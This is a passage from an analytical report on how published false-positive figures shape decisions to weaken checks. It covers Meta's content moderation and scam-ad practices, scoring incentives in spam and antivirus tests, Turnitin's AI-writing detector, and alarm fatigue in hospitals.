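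How much of the drop in mistakes came from better accuracy depends heavily on how far removals of ordinary posts fell. If removals had not fallen at all, the error share would have dropped to 7.5%, entirely because of better accuracy. If they had halved, the error share would still be 15%, with no gain in accuracy. Automatic removals of threats, hate and bullying fell by about half, from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, which took the numbers from a later study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. That fall is much smaller than the near-total halt the Center had warned of, but it could explain a halving of mistakes in those categories without any gain in accuracy.

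In August 2025, Meta made a larger claim in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), that weekly mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75% since the effort began. In December it published precision for the first time, reporting more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, worldwide, for the third quarter (Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025)). About one removal in ten was therefore still wrong, at the better end of the range Meta had estimated before the change.

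These two claims can both be true only if removals fell sharply. If the share of US removals that were mistakes went from 15% to 10% while mistakes fell by 75%, removals must have fallen by 62.5%. Even if the share started at 20%, removals must have halved. However, the United States may differ from the rest of the world, and the precision figure may cover a different mix of removals from the earlier estimate.

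Meta estimates precision from a sample of removals. Its *Precision* (2025) says the figure covers "the majority" of enforcement actions so far. Like any precision figure, it leaves out whatever the filters missed. It also leaves out people who wrongly lose a whole account, because it counts pieces of content. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that Meta's systems were deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that often the only way to appeal was through more AI.

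Meta also advertised that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. It again divided by all content instead of all removals, which makes the error rate look smaller. Nightingale reported that the same mistakes came to at least 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in three months, or roughly 570,000 a day.

Since then the figure has changed slowly on Facebook and faster on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026.

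### Did people see more violent content?

Prevalence is the best evidence of what the filters missed, because Meta estimates it from a sample of viewed content rather than from what the filters flagged. Meta reported little change in prevalence for most kinds of violation after January 2025. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was the clearest exception.

| Quarter | Meta's claim about mistakes | Share of Facebook views that were violent and graphic | Meta's explanation for the change |
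|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 1 or 2 in 10 removals wrong | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | US mistakes halved | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | US mistakes down over 75% | rose | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | Precision over 90% | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which affect labelling |
| Q4 2025 | Steady, apart from a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
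| Q2 2026 | Precision about 91% | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The reported share tripled between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, from about one view in 1,500 to one in 500. The entry for the second quarter of 2025 matters most because Meta gave no cause for that rise except its own changes to reduce mistakes, an admission it had little reason to invent. Meta also said it had since taken steps to limit the damage, such as better guidance for enforcement.

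The jump in the third quarter is harder to interpret, because prevalence rises if reviewers learn to recognise more violations, even when people see the same posts. Meta could have shown the effect of this by also publishing the figure under the old labelling. It had done something similar before. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) records that it restated the prevalence of violent and graphic content in 2021, and that when it changed how it counted the proactive rate in 2023, it released a table with both methods. Its summary for the third quarter of 2025 has no such comparison, so an outsider can't tell how much of the rise from 0.09% to 0.19% was real.

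The fall in the fourth quarter says more about the filters. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company credited it to adjustments in proactive detection. If that is right, filters with better settings could keep out about a fifth of the violent content that people had been seeing. (In the same quarter a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. Meta doesn't connect the two.)

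Real-world events are a plausible reason for the rise in 2026. The share rose by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram, as expected if violent news spread on both, but changing the filters on both could have the same effect. The measurement method may also have changed. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. An AI labeller that wrongly marks even a few harmless posts per thousand can inflate an estimate this small.

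Meta has since shown that it can reduce misses without giving up precision by improving a check. Between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributes to large language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Precision on Facebook stayed at about 91%.

Stable prevalence in the other categories is weaker evidence than it looks. SMEX points out that Meta measures prevalence against its own rules, which it loosened in January 2025. An insult that the rules no longer ban doesn't count as a violation, however many people see it.

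### What did outsiders find?

The largest outside study, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Safety Off* (June 2026), covered nearly 8 million comments from the six months before and after the change, on posts by the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the US House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers. To avoid the problem of changing rules, it applied Meta's current rules to both periods, using AI models to flag comments that probably broke them, according to WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026).

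But the number of comments in the sample also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. Dividing by it changes the result considerably.

| | Six months before | Six months after | Growth in number | Growth per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | 2.5 times | |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 times | 1.7 times |
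| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | none |

Threats and hate became about 70% more common per comment, but bullying did not become more common. The politicians still received four times as many threats. Part of the extra traffic may come from Meta's decision to recommend political posts again, which was separate from its decision to turn off filters.

The study also had no comparison group, and its second period began as Donald Trump returned to the presidency, when people may have been angrier on any platform. Ynetnews reports that the labelling was about 79% accurate. If the error rate stayed constant, the errors would distort the counts more than they would distort the growth. If the researchers gathered all the comments at one time, Meta and its users had more time to delete the older ones, which would exaggerate the rise.

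A Meta spokesman replied that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", according to eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026). Both findings may be correct, because comments on politicians' pages are a tiny part of what people view on Facebook, so threats there could multiply without changing the company-wide figure.

Meta's plan also relied on users to report what the filters no longer looked for. In December 2025, three US senators wrote to Meta that their staff had found many blatantly antisemitic posts that users had reported and Meta had twice reviewed and found to break no rule (Lujan, Rosen and Heinrich's *Letter to Meta* (2025)). They asked why the company had stopped removing such posts automatically. Reporting could also take a lot of work. When Meta settled an EU case in November 2026 by promising simpler tools, the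 EU's technology chief said that people would no longer need up to 20 clicks to flag illegal content (CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026)).

### Did the figure cause the change?

Meta published its mistake figures, as it had promised before turning the systems off. It first published the precision figure in December 2025, at least seven months after it turned off the first systems, which was too late to influence that decision. Meta's own statement is good evidence that misses also rose, at least for violent and graphic content.

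The documents are less conclusive about Meta's motive. Meta wrote that it turned systems off to reduce mistakes, which ties the decision to the number of wrongful removals. But it could have wanted fewer wrongful removals simply because they harm people. No published memo shows a Meta manager choosing to switch off a repairable filter to get a better number to announce.

Politics is a strong rival explanation. Zuckerberg called the recent elections "a cultural tipping point", and Ortutay (2025) reported in *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* that he named them as a catalyst. He also promised to work with Trump against foreign governments that "censor" American companies. Weeks earlier, Brendan Carr, the incoming head of the Federal Communications Commission, had accused Meta in a letter of belonging to a "censorship cartel" and raised the prospect of a government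 review, SiliconANGLE reported. A former member of Meta's content policy team argued in Tech Policy Press' *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes That Transcend Politics* that politics was only part of the reason, because Zuckerberg had defended free expression in similar terms in 2019.

Either motive explains more of the announcement than an error figure could, because dropping fact-checkers and moving review teams from California to Texas don't improve precision. Meta would probably have cut back its filters in 2025 even if it had never promised to publish a number. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that Meta switched off checks to make fewer mistakes, that people saw more violent content as a result, and that Meta used the figures it published alongside the change to present it as progress.

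### Scam advertisements

Meta also set a high threshold for banning advertisers, for a different reason. In November and December 2025, Reuters published investigations based on internal Meta documents, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces those investigations. Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. If they were less certain but still considered the advertiser a likely scammer, Meta charged more for its ads to discourage it. The company estimated that it showed users 15 billion clearly suspicious scam ads a day.

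A 95% threshold protects honest advertisers but lets many fraudulent ones keep advertising. If Meta's systems accurately gave 100 advertisers a 90% chance of being fraudulent, banning all of them would stop 90 fraudsters and wrong 10 honest businesses. Because 90% is below the threshold, all 100 keep advertising.

Judging by the documents, revenue was the main concern. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million. The cap on false positives in the earlier example counted only mistakes, but this limit also counted revenue lost when the team correctly blocked scam ads. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that the documents gave a selective view of the company's work against fraud.

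Meta delayed some checks as well. It sells most of its advertising in China through large agencies. Under a system known internally as "mistake prevention", it didn't immediately remove these agencies' ads when its filters flagged them. The ads kept running until a person reviewed them, which could take days or never happen. According to one document, the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a large audience.

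In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered Meta to disband it. Reuters found no published safety figure behind the decision. The documents mention a change of strategy and, repeatedly, the effect on revenue.

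Meta uses the proactive rate again in the figures it publishes on scams. In March 2026 it said it had removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Neither number includes the ads Meta left up because it was only 90% sure they were scams.

### A cleaner search page for regulators

The documents directly link Meta's conduct in Japan to a measure that outsiders used. Anyone can search the ads on Meta's platforms through its Ad Library. In 2024, Meta's staff realised that Japanese regulators were using these searches as a "simple test" of how well the company fought scams, according to Carrier Management (2025), which carried the Reuters report. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity.

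Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scam ads, searched for them repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They described their aim as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams. One memo reported fewer than 100 such ads in the final week and none in the last four days. Meta then drew up keyword lists for other countries to "mimic what regulators may search for".

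Stone replied that this was not misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater". The deletions protected some people, but once Meta had removed the scam ads that regulators' searches would find, regulators could learn little from a clean result about ads that used other words.

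Here the measure led Meta to add a check where regulators were looking, while it resisted a broader one. In Meta's own tests in markets that required advertiser verification, scam ads had fallen by as much as 29%. The company estimated that verifying advertisers everywhere would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, and it decided to verify them only where the law required it. A prominent Japanese legislator told the local press that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not require verification.

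## How do test scores shape spam filters and security tools?

Vendors of spam filters and antivirus software often advertise scores from outside laboratories, whereas Meta measures its own filters. A laboratory decides how many points a product loses for blocking something harmless and for missing something harmful. Those penalties determine when a vendor could raise its score by switching off part of the product.

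### Virus Bulletin's spam test

Virus Bulletin, a British company that tests security products, publishes results from its spam filter test, VBSpam, four times a year. It sends the competing filters the same live stream of spam and legitimate email. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam methodology* gives the formula for the headline figure:

final score = spam catch rate − 5 × false positive rate

Newsletters count a fifth as much as other legitimate emails, because it is less clear who wants them. A filter earns the VBSpam award if it scores at least 98 and doesn't delay mail too long. The higher award, VBSpam+, requires a catch rate of at least 99.5% and no false positives among ordinary legitimate emails. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review* (2010) used a lower penalty, three times the false positive rate, and a lower pass mark of 96.

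Suppose a filter catches 99.90% of spam and blocks 0.05% of legitimate email. It scores 99.90 − 5 × 0.05 = 99.65. The vendor finds the one rule that causes all the false positives and switches it off. The filter now catches 99.70% of spam and blocks no legitimate email. Its score rises to 99.70, although it misses three times as much spam.

In a real test the incentive can be stronger, because the sample of legitimate email is small. The June 2026 test used 97,781 spam emails, 1,177 ordinary legitimate emails and 53 newsletters (Răileanu and Luca, 2026, *VBSpam email security comparative review*). A filter couldn't have a false positive rate of 0.05% on ordinary mail in that test, because a single mistake comes to 0.084%, which lowers the filter's score by 0.42 points.

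| Filter | Spam caught | Spam missed | False positives | Final score | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on | 99.90% | 98 | 1 | 99.48 | VBSpam |
| Rule off | 99.70% | 293 | 0 | 99.70 | VBSpam+ |
| More rules off | 99.50% | 489 | 0 | 99.50 | VBSpam+ |

The vendor could let through five times as much spam and still get a slightly higher score and a better award.

One false positive in that test lowered the score as much as about 410 missed spam emails. Most of that ratio comes from the mix of mail, since the test had about 82 spam emails for each legitimate one. The formula compares rates, so for a person who receives equal numbers of both, one lost legitimate email would count as much as five missed spam emails. That weighting is fairly mild, but the condition for VBSpam+ is much stricter, because catching more spam can't make up for even one false positive.

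A real pair of results from March 2026 shows the penalty at work. Rspamd Premium missed about 955 spam emails and Zoho Mail about 1,245, Răileanu and Luca's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2026) reported. Zoho scored 98.0 and won an award. Rspamd Premium scored 96.1 and did not, because it had blocked four of the 845 ordinary legitimate emails. Without those four mistakes it would have passed. (Zoho was better at stopping the most dangerous messages, missing no malware and fewer phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or installing malware.)

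Virus Bulletin reports phishing and malware separately, but its final score counts a missed phishing email the same as a missed advertisement for fake watches. Missed spam counts for less only if some people might want it. A vendor who ranked rules by catches per false positive, as described earlier, could therefore drop a phishing rule as readily as a rule against junk advertising.

Virus Bulletin's feedback makes such a choice easy. Outside the official test periods, it usually sends each vendor a weekly report with the emails its filter misclassified, up to 400 in each category, so the vendor can trace each false positive to a rule.

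Most products in the public test seem to score well without sacrificing much spam detection. In June 2026, eight of the ten full commercial products won VBSpam+, and the lowest spam catch rate among those eight was 99.898%. But half of the products Virus Bulletin tested were in private tests with unpublished results, so the public group may be unusually good.

### Why do testers punish false positives so heavily?

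Virus Bulletin gives false positives what it calls disproportionate weight because of the damage they can do. People can quickly delete spam that reaches their inbox, but they may never learn about a job offer or an invoice that the filter blocked. The security vendor Coro (2026) makes the same argument to its customers, adding that each wrongly blocked message can create work for a small IT team.

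This is a good argument for some extra weight, but it applies better to an office inbox than to the test. Virus Bulletin takes its ordinary legitimate emails from discussion lists, and losing one of those usually matters less than losing an invoice. A phishing email that gets through can also cost a company far more than a late reply to a customer.

Another reason testers count false alarms is that a test that ignores them is even easier to game. A product that blocks everything would catch all the malware. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, has therefore included false alarms in its public tests since August 2008, according to its *Spotlight on security*. In *Details of False Alarms* (2026), AV-Comparatives argues that vendors could otherwise tune products purely to do well in tests, and that one false alarm at a customer can mean lost data or an unusable system. The laboratory also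 counts false alarms on rarely used programs, because a rule that wrongly flags an obscure file may later flag a popular one.

### Antivirus awards

Virus Bulletin once awarded its VB100 malware certification only to products that detected every item on the WildList, a list of malware in circulation, and raised no false alarms on a set of clean files (Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Procedures*). A rule for detecting any other malware could only hurt a product's chances, by flagging a clean file, so a vendor interested only in VB100 had a reason to drop every rule that the list didn't require.

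A security product used to fail Virus Bulletin's VB100 test if it wrongly flagged a single file in a clean set of 480,000. Virus Bulletin ended this all-or-nothing condition to reflect real-world use better. Its *VB100 methodology* says the company began to allow products to miss up to 0.5% of malware and wrongly flag up to 0.01% of clean files, or about ten in a set of 100,000.

The limits have since been loosened further. A product now passes if it detects at least 75% of the malware and flags no more than 0.05% of the clean files, according to Virus Bulletin's *VB100 for vendors*. A product that detects all the malware still fails if it flags 0.06% of the clean files. The low detection requirement is less worrying because VB100 covers only the scanning of files that aren't running. Many products also monitor what a program does once it starts, which may catch malware that the scan missed.

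A small set of clean files would leave the false positive rate uncertain, as in Tuzhykov's test, and Virus Bulletin's *VB100 FAQs* give this as a reason for using 100,000 files. VBSpam+ uses 1,177 ordinary legitimate emails, about a hundredth as many, so a filter that blocks none of them could still be blocking about 0.3% of legitimate mail.

AV-Comparatives groups products by how much malware they stop, then lowers the award of any product with more than ten false alarms. Its *Malware Protection Test* (2026) covered 20 consumer products in March, using 10,000 malicious files.

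| Product | Malware missed | False alarms | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure, TotalAV | 2 | 19 | Advanced |
| Kaspersky | 3 | 2 | Advanced+ (highest) |
| Fortect | 5 | 10 | Advanced+ |
| VIPRE, Total Defense | 9 | 4 | Advanced+ |

F-Secure and TotalAV stopped the most malware but got a lower award than products that missed more than four times as many files. All of these products were in the top group for protection, so F-Secure could have missed seven more files without leaving that group. If that had reduced its false alarms from 19 to 10, it would have won the highest award. Seven files in 10,000 is a small difference, and the laboratory reasonably treats such products as equals. Kaspersky did well on both protection and false alarms.

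Fortect uses the same Avira detection engine as F-Secure and TotalAV. It missed slightly more malware than they did and had about half as many false alarms, exactly the maximum allowed for the highest award. A vendor could get this result by tuning the engine for the award, but AV-Comparatives lists several ordinary reasons why products with the same engine differ, such as extra lists of known safe programs, different settings and late updates. Its report gives no evidence of which reason applies to Fortect.

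### MITRE's test for false positives

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques that hackers use. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, it imitates a known group of attackers and records which steps of the attack a security product detects. It names no winner and gives no awards, so vendors can choose which figures to advertise.

For years a vendor could do well in MITRE's ATT&CK security evaluations by making its product alert on nearly everything. In 2024 MITRE added harmless background activity, counted false positives and published the number of alerts, according to *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, by the technology research firm Forrester. Forrester wrote that some vendors had previously issued thousands of alerts in a single scenario. The changes made it harder to skew the results by setting detection to maximum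 sensitivity.

William Booth, who ran the MITRE ATT&CK evaluations, said that some vendors had "higher false-positive rates than detection rates" (CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations*). The 19 participants averaged more than 60,520 alerts, while the vendor ThreatDown reported that its own product raised 504 (ThreatDown's *2024 MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluation results*).

Vendors soon advertised the new figure too. Microsoft announced "zero false positives" and 100% detection of techniques in attacks on Linux and macOS. That 100% excludes Windows, which the evaluation also covered. SentinelOne advertised 100% detection and 88% less noise.

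The evaluation described in Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* gave each product only 20 chances to raise a false positive. A product that wrongly flagged one harmless activity in ten would still have had about a 12% chance of raising none.

Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks stayed out of the 2025 evaluation, saying they wanted to put their resources into their own products and customers. Eleven vendors took part, down from 19. The companies that left had advertised good results in 2024, so the false-positive measure is not an obvious reason for their departure. Their customers still lost a source of comparable figures.

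### Are the tested settings the ones customers get?

A score describes the product as it was set up for the test, and the laboratories differ in how much freedom they give vendors.

| Test | What a false positive costs | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| VBSpam | Five times the false positive rate; one is enough to lose VBSpam+ | Vendors normally configure their own products and need not publish the settings |
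| VB100 | More than 0.05% means failure | Vendors may ask for special settings; the report discloses significant changes |
| AV-Comparatives, consumer products | More than ten lower the award | Default settings, with one exception for potentially unwanted software |
| AV-Comparatives, business products | Depends on the test | Vendors may configure their products |
| MITRE, 2024 | No award to lose; MITRE publishes the count | Vendors had a day to change settings and try again |

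AV-Comparatives' *Which settings and conditions are used for your tests?* points out that most home users never change the default settings, so those are the fairest ones to use when testing home products. A company's IT department normally adjusts its security software, so letting vendors configure business products for a test isn't unreasonable. But a vendor's engineers who know their product is being tested may choose settings that few customers would want.

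Forrester says that vendors who claim 100% in MITRE's evaluations are likely to be doing things such as using unrealistic settings or showing only the favourable part of the results. In MITRE's test, these settings make a product more sensitive, which would produce more false alarms at a customer's office. If the customer then turned the sensitivity down, the 100% score would no longer apply to the product as they use it.

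Virus Bulletin's VBSpam test requires a version that the public can buy, and Virus Bulletin encourages vendors to publish their settings but doesn't require it. Holding back an email for an hour can improve a filter's score, because other people may report the email as spam in the meantime, so Virus Bulletin measures delivery times and withholds awards from filters that are too slow.

The best-documented case of a vendor altering a product for tests dates from 2015. Three testing laboratories, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, jointly announced that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had submitted antivirus software with Bitdefender's detection engine switched on and Qihoo's own engine switched off. Customers in Qihoo's main markets got the opposite settings by default. The laboratories said the customers' version gave considerably less protection and was more likely to raise false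 alarms, and they revoked the awards Qihoo had won that year.

For the tests, Qihoo had thus switched off a check that raised more false alarms. It left the check on for customers, so its scores misled buyers without weakening the product they used.

### Has a vendor weakened its product for a score?

Coro's results in VBSpam look at first like the example with the rule switched off.

| Test | False positives | Spam caught | Phishing caught | Final score | Award |
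|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 4 | 99.758% | 99.91% | 97.884 | None |
| March 2026 | 0 | 92.759% | 75.07% | 92.759 | None |
| June 2026 | 0 | 99.925% | 99.84% | 99.925 | VBSpam+ |

Răileanu and Luca's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025) reported that Coro, entering the test for the first time in December, caught nearly all the spam but missed the award because it had four false positives, one more than the test allowed. In the next test, it had no false positives but missed a quarter of the phishing emails.

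The reviewers did not explain these results. Coro may have raised its threshold too far after December, but a technical fault or a few large spam campaigns that it failed to recognise could also have caused them. In March, the filter caught 98.9% of the spam from one of Virus Bulletin's three suppliers but only 56% from another. Its catch rate also varied from hour to hour far more than in December, whereas a higher threshold would probably have lowered it more evenly.

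If Coro did weaken its filter to win the award, the attempt failed, because its score fell by five points. By June, its catch rate was higher than in December and it had no false positives, which suggests that Coro repaired the filter. Only Coro's own records could show what it changed in between.

Coro has since advertised "zero false positives" from another test, which Virus Bulletin introduced in 2026 for products that add a second email filter to Microsoft 365. Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* (2026) required products to catch at least 80% of the spam that Microsoft's own filter had let through, with no more than one false positive. A higher award required catching at least 95% with no false positives. Coro caught 99 of 108 spam emails and blocked none of 371 legitimate ones.

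The advertisement gives the sample size, 371 legitimate emails, and a zero from a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. The zero also leaves out five other legitimate emails that Microsoft's filter had already stopped, so the two filters together blocked 1.3% of the 376 in the test.

The scoring rules give vendors of email filters and antivirus products a clear incentive to remove checks, but there is little evidence that any vendor has acted on it. No document from these tests shows a vendor disabling a rule for its customers to win an award. The leading products also have such high detection rates that any removed checks are unlikely to have lowered them much, at least for the kinds of spam and malware that the laboratories use.

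### Turnitin's detector for AI writing

Turnitin, an American company best known for its plagiarism-detection software, has been more open about the trade-off behind its low false positive rate. In April 2023 it launched a detector that estimates how much of a student's work an AI model wrote, and advertised a false positive rate below 1%. Annie Chechitelli, its chief product officer, told the education website BestColleges that the detector found about 85% of AI writing. Turnitin let the other 15% or so through to keep false positives below 1%.

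Here a company itself linked a published figure to a higher miss rate. But it chose this balance for a new product and didn't weaken a check that was already protecting anyone. It also had a strong reason apart from advertising, since a false positive can lead a university to accuse an honest student of cheating, which does more harm than missing one AI-written essay. Spam testers also argue that false positives do more harm than misses, but the argument is more convincing here.

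Within weeks of the launch, Turnitin found that mistakes were more common when the detector marked less than 20% of a document as AI-written. It first put an asterisk beside those low scores as a warning. The detector still analyses these documents, but since July 2024 new reports have shown only the asterisk for scores from 1% to 19%. Turnitin's promise of fewer than 1% false positives applies only to documents that score 20% or more, so it excludes the range where Turnitin had found its detector less reliable.

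Outside tests in 2023 found that detectors both flagged human writing and missed AI writing. Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* tried the detector on 16 samples written by students, ChatGPT or both together. It got more than half of them at least partly wrong, and it flagged part of an essay that a high school student had written alone. Sixteen samples are too few to check a rate of 1%. A larger study by Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues, *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text*, compared 14 detectors, including Turnitin's. None reached 80% accuracy, and they mainly mistook AI writing for human writing, as one would expect if their makers wanted to avoid false accusations.

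Vanderbilt University decided that Turnitin's advertised false positive rate of 1% was too high, and switched the detector off in August 2023. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and it calculated that a 1% rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers.

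## When are alarms switched off because they sound too often?

People often ignore or disable alarms that are usually wrong, a tendency called alert fatigue, and they do so even when there is no published figure to improve. A nurse may silence a monitor at night because she wants quiet, regardless of what the hospital reports. Vanderbilt had a similar reason for switching off Turnitin's detector: it feared wrongful accusations and had no score of its own to improve. A company that advertises few false positives may be responding to the same annoyance among its users, so anyone who blames the advertisement for the removal of a check has to show that fatigue alone would not have led to it.

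### Hospital monitors

Monitors beside hospital beds sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen crosses a set limit. *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, estimated that 85% to 99% of alarms need no action from staff. If a useful alarm is one that needs action, the alarms' precision is at best 15%, slightly worse than check C in the worked example. Many of the useless alarms are correct in a narrow sense, because the patient's heart rate did cross a limit that someone had set too tight. Others come from dried-out electrodes or badly placed sensors.

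Precision is even lower on children's wards. *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, a randomised trial, cites earlier findings of 42 to 155 alarms a day for each monitored patient, with only 0.5% to 1% warranting action. Between 9% and 25% of patients cause most of the alarms, so a ward could remove much of the noise by adjusting only a few patients' monitors.

Staff may cope with frequent alarms by turning them down, switching them off or widening their limits beyond what is safe. They may also stop reacting. The Joint Commission describes a 60-year-old man in intensive care in 2010 whose monitor signalled a racing heart and falling oxygen. Staff did not respond for an hour, until a more urgent alarm showed that he had stopped breathing. He had suffered irreversible brain damage and died several days later.

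The Commission received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths. In 36 events, someone had wrongly turned alarm signals off. Another problem was missing or inadequate alarm systems, which were involved in 30 events, and in 25 the alarm was not audible everywhere. These counts can overlap because an event can have several causes. Reporting is mostly voluntary, and the Commission warns against drawing conclusions about how common such events are. It names alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor and mentions no published figure that staff were trying to improve.

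In *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition of alarm fatigue, so two studies that report a reduction in it may have measured different things.

### Overridden drug warnings

Hospital software warns doctors when a drug they are prescribing may interact badly with another. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) counted 7,098 such warnings at a Saudi hospital in 2020, of which doctors overrode 6,551 (92%). *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* also cites override rates above 90%, and describes overriding as a habit that can lead clinicians to dismiss a correct warning. But it cites evidence that such software has reduced medication errors in hospitals by as much as 81%, so a check that people mostly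 override can still prevent many errors.

An override rate can also overstate how many warnings doctors ignore. In the Saudi hospital, the most common reason doctors gave for an override, at 33%, was that they would monitor the patient as the warning recommended. Another 27% said they would adjust the dose as recommended. Doctors may therefore have followed the warning's advice in up to 60% of overrides. Some may have picked a convenient reason just to close the box, and the counts can't show how many.

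*Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* lists low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases among the causes of overrides. More specific warnings can have higher acceptance rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians accepted 63% of the warnings overall, but 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 96% otherwise. This gap suggests that clinicians read the warnings rather than dismissing them automatically, and discounted them for patients who had apparently tolerated the drug.

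### Boston Medical Center's quieter ward

Boston Medical Center removed most of the audible alarms from one unit and checked whether patients came to harm. The pilot lasted six weeks, according to Medical Xpress' *Boston Medical Center alleviates alarm fatigue by decreasing noise* (2014), and Fox News reported that the unit was a 24-bed cardiac unit. Fierce Healthcare's *Monitor adjustments reduce alarm fatigue at Boston hospital* reports that alarms fell by 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967, which is a drop from about 520 a day per bed to about 60.

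*How to Combat Alarm Fatigue* (Linson, 2014) reports that staff reviewed incidents daily and found no adverse events. Fierce Healthcare adds that staff missed no cardiac events and that Code Blue emergencies, such as cardiac arrests, fell by half.

Dropping every low-level warning would have been dangerous, because the hospital had found that only these warnings preceded life-threatening heart rhythms. It raised the warnings for a slow heart, a fast heart and heart-rate limits to "crisis" alarms, which staff must answer at once, and removed many others that needed no immediate response. Nurses also tailored the settings to each patient. Otherwise, a patient whose pulse is always slow could set off repeated crisis alarms, and staff would soon learn to ignore those too.

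The hospital then extended the changes to all 310 of its monitored beds, according to ECRI, a non-profit that studies the safety of medical technology. Alarms across the hospital fell by 60%, from about 1 million a week to 400,000. During this work, a task force noticed that a high heart rate could set off two crisis alarms, "high heart rate" and "tachycardia", which mean the same thing, so removing one would not cause staff to miss any cases.

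The pilot was too small to rule out rare harm. It covered 24 beds for six weeks, or about 1,000 bed-days, and zero adverse events is compatible with a true rate of up to three per 1,000 bed-days. Code Blue incidents are also rare in a unit that small, so their number could have halved by chance. Still, the hospital checked whether its change caused harm, which many alarm programmes don't do.

*Inpatient-Derived Vital Sign Parameters Implementation* (2017) describes a 20-bed ward that mainly treated children with heart conditions. Staff replaced the monitors' alarm limits with ones based on heart and breathing rates recorded in inpatients of each age. Alarms fell by 21%. The researchers also tracked missed calls for the emergency team, breathing emergencies and cardiac arrests.

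*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed nine intensive care studies published between 2021 and 2025. Programmes that combined several measures tended to reduce needless alarms, but the studies rarely measured what happened to patients. In one study, adjusting the alarm limits for heart and breathing rates by about 15% cut needless alarms by up to 43%. In another, tailoring the limits to each patient increased the total number of alarms. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) also found that benefits varied, and that it was uncertain how long they last.

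The Joint Commission has since made alarm safety one of its national goals, which gives hospitals a reason to show progress. But a hospital could bring its alarm count to zero by unplugging its monitors, and Ferreira and colleagues warn against treating fewer alarms as proof of safer care. Without the daily incident reviews, Boston's 89% drop in alarms would show only that the unit was quieter.

### The general alarm on Deepwater Horizon

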